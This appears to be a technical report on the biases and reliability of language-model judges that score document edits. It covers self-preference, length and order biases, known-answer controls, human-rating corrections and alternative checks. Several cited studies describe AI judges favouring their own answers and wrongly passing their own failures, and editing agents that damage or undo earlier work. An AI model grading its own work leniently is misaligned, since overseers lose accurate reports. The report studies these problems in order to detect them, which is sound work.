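All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 moved its own answers up by a moderate amount, but the other judges already placed them second on average, so it had room to move them up by only about one place.

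Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, and removing the grading criteria left it almost unchanged. The preference therefore seems to come from the text itself. Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so it isn't yet clear whether the judges that wrote the answers ranked them more accurately than the other judges did.

Numerical scores can hide a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. It probably graded all answers harshly, but other models' answers more harshly than its own.

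Judges also favoured answers from their own model family in a study of four older families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' support for the same family, because an initial comparison of each judge's support for its own family and for the others mostly measured which family wrote better answers. Gemma answers won 54.3% of the time with the Gemma judge and 45.9% with the others, counting a tie as half a win. The advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and allowing for human preferences did not reduce the overall effect.

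Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of its own family's text as to each token of other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference by 61%, but the correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

Judges can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges check requirements that a program could also verify. On a coding benchmark, most judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often, but it was 97% accurate overall, so this ratio compares small error rates. On simple writing requirements, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges showed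 the same tendency, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in direct scoring, which is a reason to score one edit at a time.

### Evidence against self-preference

Some apparent self-preference is just guessing. A judge that can't solve a maths problem and has to guess between its own wrong answer and a correct one will choose its own about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer compared with the other model's.

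Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Some judges still clearly favoured their own answers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, chose its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

In news summarisation, the task closest to the G-Eval experiment, GPT-4 instead chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on another. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours related models, it may have labelled only GPT-4's weakest summaries as inferior, which would hide some self-preference.

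Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, then graded one another's choices on coherence and three other qualities. The study found no self-preference on coherence among the eight judges that used enough of the scale, when the source was hidden and quality and leniency were controlled for. Since the models had written none of the text, this fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording.

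Labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised the average score by about 0.4 points on a scale of 1 to 7, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. But in the study by Ansari and colleagues, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference, so the effect of a label may depend on the task or on how the prompt identifies the author.

The study closest to document editing also found no self-preference. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave models drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to use only capital letters, along with a correction for each draft. A program confirmed that each correction fixed the fault and broke no other rule. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the correction in the original conversation, and a model from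 another family judged the same correction in a new conversation.

Over 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own drafts and 20.4% of valid corrections to other models' drafts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points lower for their own drafts to 2.7 points higher. This makes it unlikely that models are much more prone to reject corrections to their own drafts, but the models in the comparison also differed in strictness. Their rejection rates for other models' drafts ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on which model wrote the draft, while the rates for their own drafts were all close to 15%.

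These corrections had clear right answers, and the four models were fairly weak. Guey and Bougault caution that the result could be different for revisions of style or argument, where quality is a matter of judgement. The quality of coherence edits is often a matter of judgement too.

### When one model family edits and grades

None of these studies measured self-preference in coherence scores for edited documents, so the risk here is an inference. If a developer uses a GPT judge to compare a GPT editor with a Claude editor, the GPT editor may score higher on every document if its wording is more familiar to the judge.

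The effect may be smaller for light edits, because a document with one changed sentence contains much less of the editor's style than a heavily rewritten one.

Blind spots shared by the editor and the judge could matter even when the judge does not favour its own model family. A model that deletes the disclosure sentence and misses the problem with "the latter" may miss it again when it grades the result, and the developer would then accept an incoherent edit. The model would score the same mistake by another editor just as leniently, so the control that Roytburg and colleagues used would not count this as self-preference.

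Using the scores to select training data could make both problems worse. The judge would keep edits in a familiar style and miss faults that its model family tends to overlook, and the next editing model would learn from those edits.

### Length bias

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text regardless of content. Researchers can test for it by measuring how closely a judge's verdicts follow the difference in length between two answers, or by adding empty padding to an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes.

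Norman and colleagues contrast their results with research from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects. In their audit, the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and below 0.005 for most. They conclude that length bias is now much smaller, but warn that they used only one prompt and one measure of it.

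The figures look too small to be right. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the human annotators whose MT-Bench votes they used chose the longer answer in about 70% of comparisons. The judges in the audit agreed with human verdicts on about 83% of pairs without ties. If both percentages apply to the same pairs, the judges must have chosen the longer answer at least 53% of the time, and about 63% if they disagreed equally often whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer. Even an unbiased judge that agreed with people this often should therefore show a clear correlation with length.

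Chance alone would usually produce larger correlations too. With 2,391 comparisons and no real relationship, the typical correlation would be about 0.016 in either direction. Combining the results from both answer orders may have cancelled out the relationship. Whatever the cause, the audit is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

Other recent studies still find that length affects scores. Yang and colleagues tested judges with meaningless padding and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more out of 5. The longer answers may have deserved some of that advantage, since completeness was one of the criteria.

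Length bias varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four judges, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it differed by model family. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle images as well as text were more vulnerable to length than to answer order. A developer who switches judges can't assume that the new one has the same length bias as the old one.

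No study here tested length bias on diffs, but additions make a document longer and deletions make it shorter, so the bias could favour editors that add text. The effect on a long document would probably be small. If the relationship in the medical study held, adding one sentence to a 20-sentence document would raise the score by about log₂(1.05) × 0.59, or 0.04 points. The bias could matter for a short passage or a large addition.

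A diff complicates this, because deleting a long paragraph shortens the document but lengthens the diff. A judge that favours longer documents would penalise the deletion, while one that favours longer diffs might reward it. A preference for longer diffs would fit the higher scores that heavier revisions received in ParaReval, though length may not be the reason.

Length can't explain a preference between the two committee edits, because both leave a passage of 14 words.

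### Order bias

Order bias, or position bias, is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes. Another measure is how far the win rate of the answer shown first departs from 50%.

Norman and colleagues report that earlier studies found flip rates of 25% to 50%. In their own audit, the typical judge had a flip rate of about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of about 2%, while GPT-4o mini had a rate of 38%.

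In the same audit, the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and by 19.2 points with Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest agreement between repeated runs, at 0.992, because it gave almost the same verdicts each time, including those that depended on order.

The two measures can disagree. MiniMax M2.7 chose each position almost equally often on MT-Bench, but its flip rate was 18.1%. Flips that favoured the first answer and flips that favoured the second cancelled out in the overall share. Random variation between runs also causes some flips.

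Random variation can't explain a flip rate above 50%, however. If a judge chooses one answer with probability *p* regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.5. The older open models that Awuni and colleagues tested changed their verdicts in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma did so in 78.8%, so order must have influenced their verdicts.

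Diff notation such as `[old -> new]` puts the old version first, and a prompt containing both documents usually does too. If a judge has to choose the more coherent version, a bias towards the first position would make edits look worse than they are, and a bias towards the second would make them look better. Because the order is the same for every edit, neither repeated runs nor a larger sample would reveal the bias.

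Order bias may be especially strong when judges compare edited versions of a document, though this is also an inference, since none of these studies tested order bias with diffs. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study of 12 judges in which order mattered most when the two answers were close in quality, as two versions of a lightly edited document usually are.

The size of the effect would depend on the judge. In the audit, the wins GPT-5.4 awarded were 8.3 percentage points away from an even split. If the old and new versions deserved to win equally often, a bias of that size would produce a split of about 58% to 42%. A developer could conclude that an editor usually improves documents, or usually damages them, when it does neither.

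Even in direct scoring, where there are no competing answers to swap, the old wording could influence how the judge reads the new wording.

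## Controls, corrections and other checks to use with the score

These biases can't be seen from the scores alone. A developer can look for them by giving the judge edits whose correct scores are known, and can then correct the judge's average score using human ratings of a sample of real edits. The developer can also run separate checks for particular kinds of damage that don't use the score.

### Controls with known answers

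The committee passage supplies five controls for the illustrative 1-to-5 prompt:

| Control | Change | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | None | 5 |
| Harmless reformatting | Each sentence starts on a new line | 5 |
| Harmless rewording | "reviewed" becomes "examined" | 5 |
| Planted break | The disclosure sentence disappears | 2 |
| Repaired break | The same deletion, but "the latter" becomes "the other" | 5 |

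A judge that scores an unchanged document below 5 is either reporting faults that don't exist or counting faults that were there before the edit. Some of the identical pairs should contain an obvious fault, which shouldn't lower the score because the edit didn't cause it. The repaired break shows whether the judge lowers the score for every deletion. The score should stay the same after the harmless changes (invariance) and fall after the planted breaks (sensitivity).

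Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, used controls like these on judges of translation quality. They had language models correct a Swedish translation of medical exam questions, and three judge models decided whether each correction was an improvement. To test the judges, they planted one error in each of 250 texts and added 50 pairs of identical texts and 40 pairs in which one version had slightly better grammar. A judge passed a pair only if it gave the right answer in both orders of presentation:

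| Control | Pairs | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Number changed | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drug name in English | 50 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Left and right swapped | 50 | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Grammatical agreement broken | 50 | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Identical texts | 50 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Slightly better grammar | 40 | 20% | 27% | 38% |

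The judges found nearly all the planted errors, but they mostly rated the two versions in the subtle grammar pairs as equal. This was harmless in the study because a tie left the existing translation in place. It would be a serious fault in a coherence judge, because a judge that rates a damaged document equal to the original will let the edit through.

A control set for coherence needs planted dangling references, which are harder to spot than a missing negation when the judge is given the English original. One person can delete a sentence that a later sentence relies on, and a second person, who hasn't seen the original, can confirm that the text no longer makes sense. Some of the later sentences should be far from the deletion, to test whether the judge uses text outside the diff.

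### What good results on controls leave open

Because single judges were unreliable on real corrections, Molavi and colleagues required ten votes per correction, six from Qwen and two each from GPT-OSS and Gemma, with half of the votes in each order. A correction needed at least eight votes in favour and no more than one against, and that vote could not come from the model family that had written the correction. Qwen therefore couldn't approve a correction alone, which matters because repeated votes from one model tend to share the same errors. On 1,489 corrections, the kappa between Qwen and GPT-OSS was only about 0.2. Voting usually stopped early on corrections that had no chance of passing, so this figure mostly reflects closer cases.

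Claude Opus 5.5, which had not voted, then reviewed 160 exam questions containing approved corrections written by a model. It preferred the corrected version of 77 questions and the earlier version of 18, or 11% (95% interval 7% to 17%). It preferred the earlier version for 9% of the corrections with at least nine votes for and none against, and for 17% of the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. Molavi and colleagues had decided in advance to use the model-written corrections only if the upper end of the interval was below 10%, so they left them all out of their benchmark. Human experts might have given different figures from the model reviewer. Even so, judges that found at least 94% of planted errors seem to have approved a fair number of harmful changes.

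A small set of controls gives only a rough estimate of a judge's error rate. If a judge passes all 50 controls of one type, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. If it catches 35 of 50 planted breaks, its true detection rate is probably between 56% and 81%.

When few edits damage coherence, most of the edits a judge flags can be sound, even if the judge does well on controls. Suppose 5% of an editor's changes damage coherence, and the judge catches 70% of those but also flags 5% of the sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, it would flag 35 damaging ones and about 48 sound ones.

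A developer should keep the controls fixed and run them again after any change to the prompt or the model. Running them regularly can also reveal an unannounced update to a hosted model.

### Correcting an average with human ratings

Controls can show that a judge scores edits too high, but people have to rate a sample of real edits to measure by how much. Suppose a judge gives 2,000 edits an average score of 4.40. People and the judge both rate a separate random sample of 200 edits from the same source. On this sample, the judge's scores are on average 0.50 higher than the human ratings, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9.

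Subtracting the average gap gives a corrected average of 4.40 − 0.50 = 3.90. Its margin of error has two sources:

- The average gap has a standard error of 0.9/√200, or 0.064.
- If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 2,000 has a standard error of 0.8/√2000, or 0.018.
- Together they give √(0.064² + 0.018²), or 0.066, and a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.066, or 0.13.

The corrected average is therefore 3.90 ± 0.13. The uncorrected average, 4.40 ± 0.04, has a narrower margin, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's leniency.

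In this example, the 2,000 judge scores add little. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 200 ratings alone would give an average with a margin of ±0.14. The judge's scores narrow that margin by about as much as 30 more human ratings would. They help much more when the judge follows human ratings closely: if the gap had a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin would be ±0.07, which would take about 900 human ratings without a judge.

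The correction assumes that the average gap is the same in the rated sample as in the 2,000 edits. This can be false if the two contain different proportions of each kind of edit. Suppose the judge is 0.2 points too generous on insertions and 0.8 points too generous on deletions. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, its average gap is 0.50. But if 90% of the 2,000 edits are deletions, the right correction is 0.74 and the true average is 3.66, which is outside the interval of 3.77 to 4.03. Drawing the sample at random from the 2,000 edits avoids this problem. Otherwise, the developer should measure the gap for each kind of edit and weight the gaps to match the full set.

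Several other things can make the correction or its margin wrong:

- A new prompt or judge model changes the gap, so the old correction no longer applies.
- If a developer tuned the prompt on the 200 rated edits, the gap will look smaller there than it is elsewhere.
- If the 200 edits come from only 20 documents, they are probably not independent, and the true margin is wider than 0.13.
- If the raters themselves overlook dangling references, the correction will move the average towards their mistake.

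To compare two editors, the developer has to measure the gap between the judge's and the raters' scores separately for each, because the judge's scores may be biased towards one editor's style. With 200 rated edits per editor, the difference between their corrected averages has a margin of about 0.13 × √2, or 0.18. A pass rate needs its own correction, because subtracting 0.50 from every score doesn't give the share of edits that people would pass. The developer has to compare the judge's and the raters' pass rates on the sample.

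### How far off a single score can be

The correction works for averages but not for individual documents. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.9, a document that scored 4 has a corrected score of 3.5 with a margin of about ±1.8, which covers most of the scale.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used a method called conformal prediction, which replaces a single score with a set of possible human ratings. They tested it on SummEval, with eight summaries of each of 30 articles. It has three steps:

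1. For each text in a human-rated sample, calculate the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human rating, rounded to a whole number.
2. Sort the differences and choose one large enough to cover the required share. For 90% coverage with 120 rated texts, this is the 109th smallest.
3. For a new text, list every score within that difference of the judge's score.

If the chosen difference is 1, a judge's score of 4 becomes the set 3, 4 and 5. At least 90% of such sets should contain the human rating, provided the new texts resemble the rated ones. For coherence, the average set contained this many of the five possible scores:

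| Judge | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.04 | 2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.62 | 2.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.47 | 4.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.51 | 2.98 |

Four or five scores rule out almost nothing. These judges are old and the prompt didn't define coherence, so a newer judge with a better rubric might do better. But the results are a reason not to read much into a one-point difference between two documents.

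Gupta and Kumar also recommend accepting a score when its set has one or two members and considering human review when it has all five. This advice is weaker than it looks, because in their formula the set's size depends only on the judge's score and the chosen difference. If that difference is 2, a score of 3 always gives five possible ratings, a 4 gives four and a 5 gives three, whatever the text is like. A person would therefore review every document that scored 3 and no others.

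Set size had a correlation of 0.576 with the judges' errors when Gupta and Kumar pooled all four criteria, but only 0.16 for coherence. Much of the pooled correlation probably comes from differences between the criteria. Gupta and Kumar also acknowledge that the 90% coverage guarantee is an average over many documents, so coverage could be much lower for an unusually difficult one.

The sets are still useful for choosing a pass mark. If the chosen difference is 1 and only edits that a person would probably rate 4 or higher should pass, the pass mark has to be 5, because a person might give a 3 to an edit that the judge scores 4.

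### Cycles in pairwise comparisons

A judge comparing several versions of one document can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gupta and Kumar counted these cycles in a set of articles with eight summaries each, which gives 56 groups of three per article. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups were cycles, depending on the judge. Between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle.

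The two results are compatible, though the second sounds more alarming. Even a low rate of cycles can still produce some across 56 groups. Mistral Small did have a real problem on its worst article, where 30% of the groups contained cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts.

When a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences are inconsistent, but the cycle doesn't show which one is wrong. Removing the cycles by reversing as few comparisons as possible improved agreement with the human ranking for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for two. Having a person look at the documents with the most cycles is more practical. The absence of cycles isn't evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer version would never produce one.

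### How other checks would treat the committee edits

Several other kinds of check can accompany a coherence score. The table applies their rules by hand to the careless and careful committee edits.

| Check | What it needs | Careless edit | Careful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about references, before and after | A judge and a specific question | Should fail | Should pass |
| Map of dependent passages | A map made before the edit | May flag the last sentence | May flag the last sentence |
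| Comparison with a reference edit | A correct edit | About 0.33 out of 1 | 1 |
| Undoing the edit | A reverse instruction | Perfect | Perfect or lower |
| Object check | Rules for what must and must not change | Passes | May fail |
| Readability formula | Nothing else | 69, up from 64 | 69, up from 64 |

### Questions asked before and after an edit

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI research agents that revise long reports in response to feedback. Each research question came with a list of points that a good report should cover, averaging about 13 to 26 points depending on the dataset. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, marked each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered before and after the revision. The break rate is the share of previously covered points whose mark fell.

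The five agents dealt with more than 90% of the requests to add or correct content, but they broke an average of 31% of the points already covered. They broke 21% when the request concerned only formatting. A separate presentation score, based on ten yes-or-no questions, usually changed by less than 6 percentage points, so a report could lose a lot of its content and still look well organised.

Two of the researchers checked the judge by looking at 30 points it had marked as broken, in both versions of the report. They agreed with at least 95% of the judgments, so false alarms were probably rare. But because they looked only at points marked as broken, the check doesn't show how many breaks the judge missed.

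One of the ten presentation questions, whether cross-references are clear, nearly covers the committee problem. Its example of a fault is "see above" with nothing to point to. But the judge can skip the question if a report has no cross-references, and it might not count "the latter" as one. A developer could ask directly, "Does every expression such as 'the latter' or 'this' clearly refer to something in the text?" The answer for the committee passage should be yes before the careless edit and no after it. Nobody has measured how accurately a judge answers this question, so it needs its own controls.

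Asking the judge the same yes-or-no questions about the document before and after editing separates new faults from old ones. A change from yes to no also identifies the type of fault, which a drop in score from 4 to 3 does not. Running the questions twice on an unchanged document would show how many apparent new faults come from the judge's inconsistency.

A developer should also keep the questions from earlier rounds when a document is edited several times. Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes undid their own earlier work. One agent satisfied 90% of the requests in its first revision, but after its third revision the document satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far.

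### Tracing which passages depend on others

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing system that maps the links between parts of a document before changing it. The system divides the document into units such as paragraphs and figures. For each unit, a language model checks whether removing a nearby unit would leave the first one incomplete, ambiguous or undefined. If so, the system records a dependency. It also records explicit references such as "Figure 2".

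This is the right test for the committee passage, because removing the disclosure sentence leaves the last sentence ambiguous. But LEDGER would treat the whole passage as one paragraph and record no dependency inside it, so a developer would have to map sentences rather than paragraphs. The system also tests only a few nearby units, typically five to ten, so it could miss a sentence that depends on something much earlier.

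After an edit, LEDGER runs three checks:

- The reference check looks for explicit references in the edited units that no longer have a target. It would miss "the latter", which is neither explicit nor in the edited sentence. As written, the rule would also miss an unedited paragraph that refers to a deleted figure.
- The terminology check flags units that depend on an edited unit whose key terms have changed. With a map of sentences, it could flag "Members preferred the latter" for review, if it treats a deleted sentence as an edited one.
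- The coherence check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It flags any fall in similarity between an edited unit and related units. Because any fall counts, even a harmless rewording could trigger it.

In tests with six language models, Wang and colleagues found that the average consistency of edited documents was 57% when the model was given the full document and 76% with LEDGER. The improvement could come from LEDGER's map, its checks or both, so it doesn't show how many broken references the checks catch.

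A developer could also use the map to improve a judge's input by adding to the diff every sentence that depends on the changed text.

### Comparing with a reference edit

The main problem with using word overlap to grade edits is that unchanged text dominates the result. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with a measure of the same name, which removes the text that the original, the edit being graded and a correct reference edit all share, then applies SARI. SARI averages separate scores for the words an editor added, kept and deleted. An editor that changes nothing gets an Excision Score of 0.

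Suppose the careful committee edit is the reference. If we remove the text all three versions share, the original has the disclosure sentence and "latter", the careful edit has only "other", and the careless edit has only "latter". When we count single words, the careless edit gets full marks for deletion and none for additions or kept words, so it scores (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. A simple overlap measure comparing the full texts would give it an almost perfect score.

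The low score depends on the reference containing the repair. Another valid repair, such as "Members preferred the disclosure rule", would also lose marks because its wording differs from the reference. Excision Score therefore suits test sets with known answers better than new edits, which have no reference.

Gruzinov and colleagues tested Excision Score only on code, by checking whether programs with higher scores were more likely to pass their tests. On small bug fixes, the correlation with passing was 0.643 for Excision Score, 0.572 for SARI and about 0.51 for BLEU. When they added a long identical opening to every file, BLEU's correlation fell to about 0.45, while Excision Score's stayed the same. On a second dataset with larger edits, the measures did about equally well.

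### Undoing the edit

Another check, which needs no reference, is to have an editor make a change and then try to reverse it, and have a program compare the result with the original. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used this method in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* to test 19 models on documents from 52 fields. In one task, the model had to split a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order.

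After ten such round trips, three of the leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, each lowering the score by at least 10 points out of 100 in a single round trip. Checking a few early edits therefore isn't enough, because a model can make several perfect edits and then badly damage the document with the next one.

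The method finds lost or altered content, but not incoherence in the edited version. If the reverse instruction puts the disclosure sentence back, "the latter" makes sense again in the careless committee edit, which then matches the original and gets a perfect score. The careful edit gets a perfect score only if the model also changes "the other" back, so the check could favour the incoherent edit.

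It also assumes that the model attempts each change, since a model that did nothing would restore the original perfectly. A GPT-5.4 judge examined 12,409 steps and found at least a partial attempt in about 94% of them. About one step in six was only a partial attempt, and an incomplete change is usually easier to reverse, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field to compare the documents, because general measures were too crude. The recipe program, for example, treats 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms as the same, but 800 grams as a serious error. No general measure they tried, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained more than 25% of the variation in the programs' scores (a correlation of at most 0.5). The researchers chose how much each kind of error counts, so the judge's score wasn't necessarily wrong when it differed from a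 program's. Still, a judge's overall score is a poor substitute for checking a fact directly when a program can do that.

### Object checks and readability measures

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks edits in Microsoft Word by reading the properties of objects in the finished file. If the task is to make a numbered list, typing "1." and "2." by hand fails, because Word doesn't recognise the result as a list. Other rules check that relevant parts of the document, such as the surrounding text, haven't changed. An edit passes only if it meets every requirement.

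The best of eight AI systems passed 87.1% of the 642 tasks, and three people averaged 82.8%. Some failures would make no difference to a reader, such as an invisible character that Claude Opus 5 inserted in an equation. All the reference documents pass their own checks, which shows that the rules are consistent but not how often they wrongly reject a good edit.

Park and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't measure writing quality, and the committee passage shows why. The rules for this edit would probably require the disclosure sentence to be deleted and the other sentences to stay the same, so the careless edit would pass and the careful one would fail. Object checks are better for faults that Word can identify, such as broken list numbering, and they leave the judge to assess meaning.

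Readability and similarity measures are easier to run but no better at finding this fault. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained an editing system with rewards for readability, correct grammar and low perplexity (text that a language model can easily predict). An earlier system had learned to raise its readability score by deleting text, so they penalized edits whose embeddings moved too far from the original's. By their measure, the system preserved 93% of the meaning with this penalty and 62% without it.

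Their readability measure, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the average length of sentences and words. The original committee passage has 19 words, 31 syllables and four sentences, which gives a score of about 64. Both edited versions have 14 words, 22 syllables and three sentences, and score about 69. The damaging deletion therefore scores higher than the original and the same as the repaired one.

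The embedding penalty probably couldn't distinguish them either, because the two versions differ by only one word. It measures how much meaning the edit preserved, and an incoherent edit can preserve nearly all of it. Parkar and colleagues report human ratings of 4.9 out of 5 for preserved meaning and 4.4 for the quality of the edits, but neither rating isolates coherence. Perplexity might rise when a reference no longer makes sense, since de Langis and colleagues found that contradictory sentences were less predictable to the models they tested. In a long document, though, one surprising word would have almost no effect on the average.
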